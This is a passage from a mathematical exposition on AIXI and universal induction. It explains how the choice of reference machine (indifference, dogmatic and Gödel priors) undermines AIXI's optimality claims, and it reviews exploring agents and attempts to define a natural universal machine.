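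But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the search never succeeds. It can prove that if the search succeeds, no program qualifies as trustworthy. If it could also prove that some program is trustworthy, it could prove that the search never succeeds, which is impossible. AIXItl therefore ends up with an empty list of programs, whatever its limits on time, program length and proof length, and cannot choose any action.

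$U$ and $U'$ compute the same function, so the prior has not changed and AIXI itself would behave identically on both. Only AIXItl does worse, because it reasons about the machine's description. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and describes a simpler approximation that requires no proofs and gets ever closer to an almost optimal AIXI the longer it runs. This approximation avoids the Gödel prior but is still exposed to the indifference and dogmatic priors.

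### How far the bad machines are from an ordinary one

Leike and Hutter also calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths between an ordinary machine $U$ and a bad machine $U'$ in both directions. The table lists these bounds, and its row for the Gödel prior comes from Leike's thesis. $K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for $U$ on $U$ itself, and PA stands for Peano arithmetic.

| Bad machine $U'$ | Extra bits for $U$ to run programs for $U'$ | Extra bits for $U'$ to run programs for $U$ | Example of the last figure |
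|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime $m$ | $K(U)+K(m)+O(1)$ | $m$ | 1,000 for a lifetime of 1,000 steps |
| Dogmatic prior, policy $\pi$ | $K(U)+K(\pi)+K(\varepsilon)+O(1)$ | $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ | 7 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
| Gödel prior | $K(U)+K(\text{PA})+O(1)$ | 0 | 0 |

For the indifference prior, the last figure grows with the lifetime, so the machine must be very far from $U$ if the agent is long-lived. For the dogmatic prior, it depends only on $\varepsilon$. A complicated policy such as the lookup table makes $U'$ long to describe on $U$, but programs for $U$ still need only the same few extra bits on $U'$. The first bound in the last row is loose, because the two machines give the same output for every program and so neither needs extra bits.

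For $\varepsilon=0.01$, a dogmatic machine $U'$ can read seven bits and then a program for $U$. If the seven bits are all zeros, it runs the program normally. For the other 127 patterns, it runs the program until the agent departs from $\pi$, then gives zero reward forever. The ordinary mixture $\xi$ has a share of 1/128, or about 0.0078, so departing from $\pi$ is worth at most that much. This fits the weights $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ in Leike's thesis. With the original weights of $\varepsilon/2$ and $1/2$, not scaled up, the prefix needs eight bits.

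For a simple policy such as "do nothing", $K(\pi)$ is also small, so both compilers are short. A predictor that used $U'$ instead of $U$ would lose at most seven extra bits in total, and none on the percepts that AIXI receives while it follows the policy.

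## Which claims that AIXI is optimal survive the bad machines?

Leike writes that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both non-trivial and independent of the prior. He was replying to Hutter, who wrote in his 2005 book on AIXI that he expected the agent to be universally optimal. Hutter's proofs that AIXI is optimal in several senses are still correct, but some of these properties belong to every policy, and others hold only on AIXI's own machine or in a narrower class of environments.

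### A property that every policy has

A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. AIXI has the highest average value under the mixture's weights, and a policy that beat it in this way would have a higher average, since all the weights are positive. The proof works for any positive weights, so it also covers an AIXI that does nothing because of a dogmatic prior.

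Leike and Hutter proved that among all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose that a policy $\tilde\pi$ beats a policy $\pi$ in this sense. The two must differ somewhere that matters, so there is a shortest history $h'$, of $k-1$ steps, after which they choose different actions and rewards still count. Now consider an environment $\mu$ that reproduces the percepts of $h'$ during the first $k-1$ steps. If the agent's next action is $\pi(h')$, it pays 1 forever, and otherwise it pays 0 forever. Both policies earn the same until step $k$, so

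$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}-V^{\tilde\pi}_{\mu}=\frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_1}>0 .$$

Hence $\tilde\pi$ does worse than $\pi$ in $\mu$, which contradicts the assumption.

The environment $\mu$ is computable even if neither policy is, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action. The environment also has finitely many internal states, so the result holds for much smaller classes of environments too. For example, any rival to the policy "do nothing" must move at some point, and some environment rewards only an agent that stays still at that point. Leike extended the proof to policies that randomise.

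### A score that depends on the machine

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The *Legg-Hutter score* is the average value of a policy over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi .$$

AIXI has the highest score because it is defined as the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound of this measure, and treats the incomputability of both as the main difficulty. But AIXI is sure to reach the upper bound only if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

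No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, since the mixture includes an environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. A policy that minimises expected reward under $\xi$ has the lowest score. This policy is as hard to find as AIXI, because replacing every reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns minimising reward into maximising it.

Leike and Hutter showed that some reference machine gives an AIXI that scores within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of this minimum. They store the minimising policy's actions for enough steps that discounting makes the rest negligible, which gives a computable policy that scores within $\varepsilon/2$ of the minimum. A dogmatic prior then produces an AIXI whose value is within $\varepsilon/2$ of that policy's value in every environment, and therefore in $\xi$.

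Keeping AIXI fixed and changing the measure is just as easy. Let $a$ be AIXI's first action, and let $\nu$ be an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent starts with $a$ and reward 1 forever otherwise. The mixture $\xi'=(1-\varepsilon)\nu+\varepsilon\xi$ is universal. AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$ on it, and every policy with a different first action scores at least $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, a machine with roughly this prior needs only ten extra bits to run programs written for the original one.

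Under the same mixture, if there are two actions and $\varepsilon=0.001$, no deterministic policy has an intelligence score between 0.001 and 0.999. A policy that starts with the good action scores above 0.999 and one that starts with the bad action scores below 0.001, so the score depends almost entirely on the first action. In his thesis, Leike restricts this result to deterministic policies because a policy that tosses a coin over its first action scores about one half.

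Conversely, any computable policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum on some machine, again one with a dogmatic prior. On a machine with an indifference prior, all policies have the same score, so the measure cannot rank agents.

### Success with someone else's exploration

Hutter's theorem about ergodic environments is one case of a more general result about *self-optimising* policies. Given a class of environments and a policy $\pi'$ that generates the history, a policy is self-optimising if, in every environment of the class, its value on those histories approaches the best possible value. Hutter proved that if any policy has this property, the Bayes-optimal policy has it too. The theorem only requires the prior weights to be positive, so it holds for every choice of machine.

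Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion, because Hutter's original statement was not explicit about which policy generates the histories. That policy can differ from the agent's own, so a Bayesian agent that would never explore by itself can still act well after another policy has explored for it. This suggests following an information-seeking policy until AIXI's value is close to the best possible, and then switching to AIXI. Leike points out that an agent can't do this, because it would have to know the true environment to tell when to switch.

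For AIXI the theorem has a more basic limitation: no policy is self-optimising in the class of all computable environments.

### Why AIXI stops exploring on every machine

*Asymptotic optimality* depends on the gap, at each step of the history the agent itself produces, between the best value still attainable and the value of the agent's policy. A policy is *strongly* asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero with probability one in every computable environment, and *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average gap up to step $t$ tends to zero.

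Laurent Orseau proved in work published in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI has neither property. Leike gives a version of the proof with two actions. The safe action always gives reward 1/2. The exploring action leads into a corridor that gives no reward and eventually returns to the start. The corridor gets longer over time, so that when an agent enters it at step $t$, only a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's remaining discount weight falls after it leaves. Its value on entering is therefore at most $1/t$.

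Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of its own value would approach the true value, so at the moments of entry the estimate would approach zero. But this environment, $\mu$, is deterministic, so data from it never lower its weight below the initial $w_\mu$. Always taking the safe action would earn 1/2 in $\mu$, and AIXI follows the policy it estimates to be best, so its estimate of its own value is always at least $w_\mu/2$. AIXI must therefore stop entering the corridor after some step $t_0$.

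Now take a second environment that is identical up to $t_0$, but gives a reward of 1 for the exploring action from then on. AIXI receives the same percepts as before and so makes the same choices. It gets a reward of 1/2 forever when it could get 1, and both the gap and its average stay near 1/2. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

This proof applies to every universal prior because the hostile environment is chosen after the machine is fixed. The machine affects only how long AIXI may go on exploring. If we ignore the error in AIXI's estimate and set $w_\mu=2^{-10}$, the contradiction begins once $1/t$ falls below $2^{-11}$, after step 2,048. Each extra bit in the code for $\mu$ doubles that number.

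In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike explains that such optimality would require the agent to explore infinitely often, each time for a whole effective horizon, because the environment can change after the agent stops exploring.

### Agents that keep exploring

Researchers have built several agents that meet this requirement. Lattimore's *BayesExp* behaves like AIXI unless it expects its beliefs to shift by more than a threshold, which falls over time. It then spends a whole effective horizon learning as much as it can. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains that these periods of exploration become rare because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain.

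Leike proved an asymptotic guarantee for a version of Thompson sampling that draws a new environment after each effective horizon. For deterministic environments, Leike gives roughly the following intuition. If an environment overestimates the reward achievable in the true one, the agent finds this out by following its policy. If an environment underestimates that reward, following its policy may not expose the mistake. But the weight of the true environment does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing environments whose policies are good in the true one, and the resulting rewards refute the pessimistic hypotheses. Leike proves the general case differently.

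*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that a randomising agent can achieve strong asymptotic optimality, which Leike and Hutter had listed as impossible in 2015. The more the paper's agent, Inq, expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty, the more likely it is to explore.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, the most recent agent of this kind. AIXI predicts percepts and plans ahead, whereas AIQI directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it acts at random at a small fixed rate $\tau$. The table compares the guarantees.

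| Agent | How it explores | Guarantee for the gap | Condition on discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Long bursts when it expects to learn enough | Its average over time tends to zero | The effective horizon must grow more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | Follows the best policy of a randomly drawn environment | Its expected value tends to zero | None |
| Inq | Random bursts, likelier when it expects to learn more | It tends to zero with probability one | The effective horizon must stay bounded |
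| AIQI | Random actions at a fixed rate | It ends up at or below a chosen $\varepsilon$ with probability one | Geometric, or weights that fall faster |

When the reward at time $t$ is weighted by $1/t^2$, the effective horizon grows in proportion to $t$. A single burst of exploration then takes up a constant fraction of the agent's history, and no deterministic policy can be even weakly asymptotically optimal.

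AIQI's guarantee also requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that its hypotheses must include the actual distribution of rewards under its own behaviour, which depends on those hypotheses. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, a known theoretical device. For a discount factor of 0.99 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, their theorem requires the rate $\tau$ of random actions to be at most 1 in 10,000.

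They also proved that AIQI eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value for any mixture over the class. The same AIQI therefore ends up nearly optimal by the standards of every reference machine, including the dogmatic ones. AIXI with a dogmatic prior is also optimal by that prior's standards, but the two agents can behave quite differently because each is judged after its own history. AIQI sooner or later departs from the policy that the dogmatic prior prescribes, and then learns whether doing so leads to hell.

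None of these guarantees depends on the reference machine, but the waiting time does. Under a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$, about one draw in a hundred has no hell, so a Thompson sampler that follows each draw for 459 steps waits about 45,000 steps on average before the first such draw. Securing obedience for 459 steps requires an $\varepsilon'$ of about $2^{-918}$, and the sampler would then wait for something like $2^{918}$ draws. Leike acknowledges that asymptotic criteria ignore any finite number of steps, so an agent that satisfies them can be arbitrarily lazy at first.

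### A disputed repair

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI* in 2023. It replaces AIXI's planning with a model of its own behaviour, and takes the action that looks best if it then acts as that model predicts. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) relies on their proof that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's to conclude that Self-AIXI also has the maximal Legg-Hutter score.

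Following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, Kim and Lee reject the original proof of Self-AIXI's asymptotic optimality because it rests on unjustified assumptions. They make the agent take random actions at a fixed rate, as in AIQI, and prove that it is then asymptotically optimal up to an $\varepsilon$ that depends on the rate.

The inference about the score has a separate problem. Leike and Hutter define the score as a discounted value from the first step, so early behaviour counts most. An agent that resembles AIXI only in the limit may lose most of the available score before then. Even if it reached the maximum score, that would still be the maximum on one machine.

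### The price of exploring everything

Leike and Hutter doubted from the start that weak asymptotic optimality was a good standard. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap. Leike adds that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

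*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves a version of this worry. It assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches 1, which would mean near-maximal reward forever. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying everything, because something better always remains conceivable. For any event, with probability one, either the event happens or the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunity left to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself even if it tried. This holds however destruction is defined.

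AIQI's random actions show how this happens. With four possible actions and $\tau=0.0001$, it takes each action with probability at least 0.000025 at every step. If one action always leads into a trap, AIQI will enter the trap after at most 40,000 steps on average. An AIXI whose prior kept it in its corner would avoid that trap for as long as it stayed there.

Exploration does much less harm in environments where the agent can recover from mistakes. Leike calls an environment *recoverable* if the loss from following even the worst policy up to step $t$, and only then switching to the best, tends to zero as $t$ grows. *Regret* is the total undiscounted reward that an agent loses compared with the best policy. Leike proved that in recoverable environments, Thompson sampling's regret per step tends to zero if the discount weights decline steadily and the effective horizon grows more slowly than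 time. Geometric weights meet these conditions, but they make recoverability a very strong requirement, because the horizon never grows and the agent has no more time to recover later than it had at the start. Weights of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ avoid this problem.

For environments where mistakes can be permanent, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality because the mentor may be far from the best possible policy. In a simple simulation with permanent traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically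 optimal agents.

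## Can mathematics single out a natural machine?

An agent that explores enough eventually overcomes the effects of a bad reference machine, but it may destroy itself first. It would be safer to exclude bad machines from the start. They look contrived, since their designers added a scrambling code or a punishment by hand. But "contrived" has no mathematical definition, and all of these machines are universal.

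*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists identifying "natural" machines as an open problem. Ideally, Hutter wanted to find the single best machine. Failing that, he suggested defining a class of machines for each desirable property and proving that some machine belongs to every class. He called this the most important open problem in universal induction and probably the hardest. He also expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, including the machine. The dogmatic prior is a counterexample to this expectation, which he noted nobody had proved.

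As a candidate for the grander aim he pointed to an approach that Markus Müller first circulated in 2006 and published in 2010.

### Machines that emulate one another

Müller wanted a probability $\mu(U)$ for every universal machine $U$, high for ordinary machines and low for contrived ones. With such probabilities he could define a machine-independent probability for a string $s$,

$$P(s)=\sum_U \mu(U)\,P_U(s),$$

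and take $-\log_2 P(s)$ as its machine-independent complexity. His clue was that $U_{\text{bad}}$, the machine with a one-bit code for a million random bits, can emulate $U_{\text{nice}}$ easily but is hard for $U_{\text{nice}}$ to emulate. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard to emulate.

To make this precise, he used the fact that feeding a machine one bit turns it into another machine. After reading the bit $b$, the machine $U$ acts on any further input $y$ as the machine $U_b$, where $U_b(y)=U(by)$. For example, a machine $V$ might skip any zeros at the start of its input and, after the first 1, run the rest on $U$. This machine remains $V$ after reading a 0 and becomes $U$ after reading a 1.

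If $U$ is universal, at least one of $U_0$ and $U_1$ is too. $U$ can emulate some other universal machine $W$ by reading a prefix. The first bit of that prefix turns $U$ into $U_0$ or $U_1$, which can still emulate $W$ and, through $W$, every other machine.

The process is a random walk over the universal machines, counting machines that give the same output on every input as one. Each step feeds the current machine a bit. If both bits lead to universal machines, a coin flip decides between them, and if only one does, the walk goes there. From $U_{\text{bad}}$, a 0 leads to a machine that can print only the million random bits, so the walk always moves to $U_{\text{nice}}$. To return, it has to draw about a million specific bits.

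Write $E(V,U)$ for the probability that one step leads from $V$ to $U$. Müller looked for probabilities that a step leaves unchanged:

$$\mu(U)=\sum_V \mu(V)\,E(V,U),\qquad \sum_U\mu(U)=1.$$

Such a $\mu$ is a *stationary distribution*. It assigns a machine high probability if other probable machines often turn into that machine. The walk can get from any universal machine to any other, and it doesn't run in fixed cycles because it can stay at machines like $V$ for a step. The standard theory then implies that either there is exactly one stationary distribution, which gives the long-run share of time the walk spends at each machine wherever it starts, or the probability of finding the walk at any given machine tends to zero.

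### A chain with no way back

Unfortunately, the probabilities tend to zero. Müller's proof uses a machine $M_1$ that reads its input in blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. After the first block of all zeros, it passes the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine $U$. If there is no such block, it prints a one for each complete block. Let $M_i$ be $M_1$ after it has read $i-1$ blocks, none of them all zeros. Every $M_i$ is universal, because $i$ zeros turn it into $U$. They are all different, because $M_i$ prints $i-1$ ones if it gets no further input.

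Over the next $i$ bits, a walk at $M_i$ goes to $U$ with probability $2^{-i}$, when the bits are all zeros. Any other block takes it to $M_{i+1}$. So $M_{10}$ becomes $M_{11}$ in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The probability that a walk from $M_1$ never leaves the chain is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}\left(1-2^{-i}\right)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac78\cdots\approx 0.2887.$$

Most departures from the chain happen early. The probability of still being on it is about 0.33 after three blocks and 0.289 after ten, and it hardly changes after that.

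A walk that stays on the chain never returns to $M_1$. Because all the universal machines can turn into one another, this implies that the walk visits each machine only finitely many times, so there is no stationary distribution.

Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus because each machine in the chain emulates many slightly altered copies of itself. He names the theorem after Markoff Chaney, a character in the *Illuminatus!* novels. The chain defeats the criterion that a machine is natural if random input tends to lead to it, because a designer can make nearly every input lead to the next machine on a list the designer chose.

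### Renaming the outputs

Müller has a second proof that does not use the chain, which matters because one might try to repair the walk, for example by adding a rule against such chains. Let $\sigma$ be a computable renaming, a rule that gives every string a new name and uses every string as a name exactly once. Write $\sigma\circ U$ for the machine that runs $U$ and then renames the output. If $U$ is universal, so is $\sigma\circ U$, because it can imitate any machine $T$ by having $U$ imitate the machine that runs $T$ and then undoes the renaming.

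Renaming affects only outputs, so if a 0 turns $V$ into $U$, it also turns $\sigma\circ V$ into $\sigma\circ U$. Renaming therefore leaves the probabilities of all the steps unchanged. A stationary distribution would be unique, so it would have to give $U$ and $\sigma\circ U$ the same probability.

Let $\mu(s)$ be the total probability of all the machines that print $s$ when they get no further input. Since $U$ and $\sigma\circ U$ are equally probable, $\mu(s)=\mu(\sigma(s))$. For any string $t$, some renaming swaps $t$ with the string 0 and changes nothing else, so $\mu(t)=\mu(0)$. There are infinitely many strings and their probabilities add up to at most one, so $\mu(0)=0$. But some universal machines print 0 without further input, and a stationary distribution gives every machine a positive probability, so $\mu(0)>0$, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises for any set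 of machines that contains enough renamed versions of its members.

### Sets on which the walk settles

Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, we fix a short string $u$ and a universal machine $U$ that can emulate every machine through prefixes that do not contain $u$. We then change every machine so that it resets whenever $u$ appears in its input, ignoring what came before and carrying on as $U$. Wherever the walk is, its next few bits are $u$ with probability at least $2^{-\ell(u)}$, so it keeps returning to the reset version of $U$. In the long run it spends at least that share of its time there, which is a quarter if $u$ has two bits and about a thousandth if it has ten.

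On such sets, the method removes some of the peculiarities of single machines. For example, if a set contains, for each of its machines, another that inverts every bit of the output, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. Müller also proves that, under some further conditions on the set, $\mu(s)$ equals the weighted average over machines he started with, provided that $P_U(s)$ in that average is replaced with how often $U$ prints $s$ on inputs of a fixed length.

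The result still depends on $u$ and $U$, as he notes, and the dependence can be severe. Suppose $u$ is 11 and $U$ outputs the million random bits when given the one-bit program 0. The walk spends at least a quarter of its time at the reset version of $U$, and the next bit is a 0 at least half the time, so those million bits get a probability of at least 1/8. A method meant to expose $U_{\text{bad}}$ therefore gives $U_{\text{bad}}$'s special string a high probability when the machine chosen for resets is like $U_{\text{bad}}$.

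Nor can we single out one of these sets as the natural one. If a set has a stationary distribution, renaming all its machines gives a set that also has one, with the same probabilities attached to the new names. By the symmetry proof, a set with a stationary distribution never contains all the renamed versions of its members, so some renaming produces a different set that is just as good. In the reset example, renaming all the outputs has the same effect as choosing $\sigma\circ U$ instead of $U$ as the machine to reset to.

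### Must every other attempt fail?

Müller concludes that neither this method nor any similar one can remove machine-dependence completely. He gives the example of a gas in a box. To measure the complexity of its state, we first have to write the state as a string, and we might list the positions of the particles before their velocities or the other way round. Any two such encodings differ by a computable renaming. Nothing about the gas makes one of them correct, so its complexity will always have at least this ambiguity.

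The theorems themselves are narrower, covering only one process and the sets of machines on which it might run. The same reasoning shows more generally that no criterion can select a single machine if it does not distinguish a machine from its renamed versions. A successful criterion would have to use some feature that renaming changes. The random walk uses no such feature, because it treats machines with the same outputs as identical, however they are built. But a renamed machine may well need a longer table of rules than the original, and the proofs do not rule out preferring the shorter table. Müller remarks that there are several inequivalent ways to read the output from a machine's tape, so this preference may still depend on a choice of encoding. That is a reason for doubt rather than a proof, and Müller writes only that "we think that all those attempts must fail".

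The size of the remaining ambiguity also matters. Renaming strings by $\sigma$ changes their complexity by at most about the length of a program for $\sigma$. Swapping positions and velocities takes a short program, so it hardly changes the complexity of the gas. A renaming that made the million random bits simple on $U_{\text{nice}}$ would take about a million bits to describe. We could therefore allow only simple renamings, but we would need a reference machine to measure how simple they are.

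We can make the argument exact for sequence prediction. Most renamings are irrelevant there because they scramble the order in which the symbols arrive. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, allows only computable renamings that take the two one-bit extensions of any string to the two one-bit extensions of its new name, as inverting every bit does. He proves that such a renaming leaves the set of all Solomonoff priors unchanged, once they are rescaled into ordinary probability measures. As above, the proof is that a universal machine with renamed outputs is still universal.

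Although the set is invariant, none of its members is. Inverting the bits at chosen positions is also a renaming of this kind, and it can turn any $n$-bit string into any other. A prior that stayed the same under all such renamings would therefore have to give each $n$-bit string the probability $2^{-n}$. That is the fair-coin prior, which fails dominance and whose predictions never change with the data. Every Solomonoff prior therefore favours some encodings over others.

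Müller responds by keeping all the machines. *Law without law* proposes a theory in which algorithmic probability determines the probabilities of what an observer sees next. He says that there is no correct machine or clever average "as a matter of principle", which he relates to Goodman's riddle, and he accepts only the predictions that are the same on every universal machine. For example, if a program can check for some regularity, and the regularity has always held, the probability that it continues tends to one. How quickly it does so depends on the machine, as does the probability of the next bit at any particular moment, which can be almost anything. In an imaginary dialogue, a physicist brought up on quantum theory objects that a good theory should provide the probabilities. The reply is that nature may not contain enough structure to determine them, just as in quantum theory nature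 does not determine the results of individual measurements.

This position suits long-run prediction, where the results from different machines converge. It would be of little use to an agent, which has to choose its next action now. Any computable policy is almost optimal on some universal machine, so conclusions that hold for every machine would rule out almost none of these policies.

### Averaging over machines

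Müller's weighted average needs only some probability for each machine, and one could choose these probabilities directly instead of deriving them from a random walk. In August 2026, Young worked out what that would give. The purpose was to model learning from a collection of separate sequences, as when a language model trains on many documents. The scheme starts with a *hyperprior* $\mathcal H$, which gives a weight to every universal machine, and predicts with

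$$P_{\mathcal H}(x)=\sum_i \mathcal H(U_i)\,P_{U_i}(x).$$

No program can decide in general whether a machine is universal, so a computable list that includes all the universal machines may have to include others as well. Young's theorem, that such averages are exactly the universal mixtures, still applies because it holds for any computable list of lower semicomputable semimeasures that includes every universal mixture.

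In one direction, the proof only has to expand an item. Some item on the list is a universal mixture, and replacing it with its own components gives every semimeasure a positive weight. For the other direction, take any universal mixture $\xi$ and any average $c$ over the list. Since $c$ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, it is one of the components of $\xi$. Remove a small part $\delta$ of its weight and scale up what remains, and the result is another universal mixture $\xi'$, with

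$$\xi=(1-\delta)\,\xi'+\delta c .$$

But $\xi'$ is on the list, and $c$ is an average over the list, so $\xi$ is also an average over the list. Young credits an AI assistant with an initial proof of a narrower result that grew into this theorem. The argument is short enough to check by hand.

Averaging over machines therefore yields only priors that single machines already have, and a prior over hyperpriors would add nothing. If the hyperprior gives half its weight to $U_{\text{bad}}$, the million random bits get a probability of at least 1/4. We could give simpler machines more weight, but we would then need a machine on which to measure simplicity.

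The hyperprior does let data revise the choice of machine. Each new sequence multiplies a machine's weight by the probability that the machine assigned to the sequence. The updated average, suitably rescaled, is again the prior of some universal machine, so Young describes conditioning on a dataset as changing the reference machine. The usual bound on excess log loss still holds, with the true machine's weight in the hyperprior replacing the true hypothesis's weight, and it applies to the whole collection of sequences, however many there are. Young acknowledges that the scheme depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

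Young presents the theorem as a partial answer to Hutter's problem. If some class of universal machines is especially good for induction, we cannot obtain it by averaging over universal machines with arbitrary weights, because this produces every universal mixture, including badly biased ones. The theorem excludes one way of looking for natural machines, but it does not identify any property they should have.

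Leike calls Müller's attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, and suggests that any definition of "natural" should exclude the machines behind the indifference, dogmatic and Gödel priors. This would fit Hutter's more modest plan, with one property for each failure to be avoided. But such properties are hard to state. The dogmatic prior only gives more weight to an environment that every universal mixture already contains, so the definition would have to set a limit on that weight. No condition on the weights could exclude the Gödel machine, because its prior is an ordinary one.

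## Would agreeing on a simple machine, or adding background knowledge, be enough?

Even if mathematics can't single out a machine, people could agree on one, as they agreed on the length of the metre. According to Bauwens and colleagues, the claim that one string is simpler than another would then have an objective, if somewhat arbitrary, meaning, and theorems could give their constants as numbers. Several researchers have proposed specific machines.

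### Languages built for the purpose

Levin hoped the machine he proposed in a 1977 paper would keep the additive constant to tens of bits. He called his constructions very simple and mostly not original, and thought the paper's value might lie in its choice of goals.

Gregory Chaitin, another founder of the theory, used a version of LISP, a programming language in which programs are nested lists in parentheses. He used it to describe one random number, the probability that his machine halts when fed coin flips, using equations in whole numbers. He did not claim that his version of LISP was concise.

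Chaitin also wrote programs that replace unspecified constants with numbers. One of them is for printing a string literally. A prefix-free program has to show where the string ends, and a simple way is to write every bit twice and finish with two unequal bits, so that 0101 becomes 0011001101. In the fourth version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, the LISP program that decodes this takes 140 bits, or 20 characters of seven bits each. The same method takes 168 bits in the alternative version, where the notation requires two more pairs of parentheses, and 1,104 bits in the course version, where the LISP spells out names such as "lambda" and "read-bit".

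The lambda calculus is a notation from the 1930s in which everything, including data, is a function. Chaitin considered it even more elegant than LISP, but too slow to use. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* (algorithmic information theory) recounts John Tromp's reply that the slowness came from choices such as counting in unary. Tromp designed a binary form of the calculus for studying explicit constants. In this form, 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and $n$ ones followed by a zero stand for the input of the $n$th enclosing function. The function that returns its input unchanged is 0010.

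The binary code for lambda terms wastes little space. Grygiel and Lescanne (2014) found in *Counting Terms in the Binary Lambda Calculus* that the number of valid terms of $n$ bits grows roughly like $1.963^n$. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, so even the most compact code possible would shorten the encodings of long terms by less than 3 per cent.

*Combinatorics of λ-terms* (2016) credits Tromp's encoding with compact interpreters for both the lambda calculus and combinatory logic, a related notation without variables. In combinatory logic, according to Bauwens and colleagues, the universal program takes only 425 bits. Tromp also proved that on the prefix-free version of his machine

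$$K(x,y)\le K(x)+K(y\mid x^*)+1876,$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest program for $x$, and $K(y\mid x^*)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $y$ when given $x^*$. Chaitin's LISP has a constant of 56 in a similar inequality, but there the program for $y$ gets no help from $x$, so the two figures are not comparable. Neither figure measures how far the language is from any other, which depends on the shortest interpreter for one language written in the other.

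Even the definition of a prefix-free machine varies. *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT* points out that Tromp's version changes the rule for reading the output instead of restricting the set of valid programs, so it is not prefix-free in Chaitin's sense.

Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil, later with Fernando Soler-Toscano, avoided choosing a language by running large numbers of small Turing machines and counting how often they output each string. The method relies on a theorem that a string's prefix complexity differs by at most a constant from $-\log_2$ of the probability that a universal prefix-free machine prints it on random input.

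Suppose the machines have two symbols and $n$ states, and each rule writes a symbol and then either halts or moves left or right and enters a state. There are then $(4n+2)^{2n}$ machines, which is 10,000 for two states and about 26.6 trillion for five. If at least one five-state machine prints a string, that string has a frequency of at least one in 26.6 trillion, so its estimated complexity cannot exceed 45 bits. This method gives figures for very short strings such as Kolmogorov's 0110, where the additive constant usually outweighs everything else. But the frequencies depend on the class of machines, so another alphabet or kind of device could give different ones.

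Bauwens and colleagues know of nobody besides Chaitin who has made essential use of his machine, just as with Levin's. Most theorems don't need a standard machine, and a mathematician who wants small constants can build a custom one. In combinatorics, a fixed language would give definite but huge numbers, and the cases Bauwens and colleagues discuss often have proofs that don't use Kolmogorov complexity.

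A standard language could also affect an agent's behavior in ways the language's designers never considered. In the binary lambda calculus, the function that returns the first of two inputs is 0000110, and the function that returns the second is 000010, which is one bit shorter. These two terms can represent the two values of a bit, but which of them means 1 is a convention. Suppose two environments behave alike until the agent tries something new. After that, one is a trap that gives reward 0 forever, and the other gives reward 1 forever. If their programs differ only in this term, the convention makes the trap either twice or half as probable as the other environment. In the earlier example with options A and B, the agent never tried B if the trap was at least as probable as the high reward.

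### Requiring short compilers

Hutter's 2005 book contains a condition that could exclude contrived machines without selecting a single one. As Leike and Hutter describe it, a machine qualifies if a reference machine $U$ can run its programs using a short compiler, which adds few bits. They say one could also require the machine to run programs for $U$ with few extra bits. The aim is to limit the bias a designer can introduce by giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments.

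Each requirement excludes some bad machines. Müller's $U_{\text{bad}}$ has a million random bits built in, so its compiler on $U$ is too long. To run programs for $U$, the machine behind the indifference prior needs one extra bit for every step of the agent's lifetime, so it fails the reverse requirement if the lifetime is long. But the Gödel machine in Leike's thesis meets both, because it needs no extra bits to run programs for $U$, and its compiler only has to describe Peano arithmetic.

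A dogmatic machine for a simple policy such as "do nothing" can also pass both, since both compilers are short. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it needs seven extra bits to run programs for $U$.

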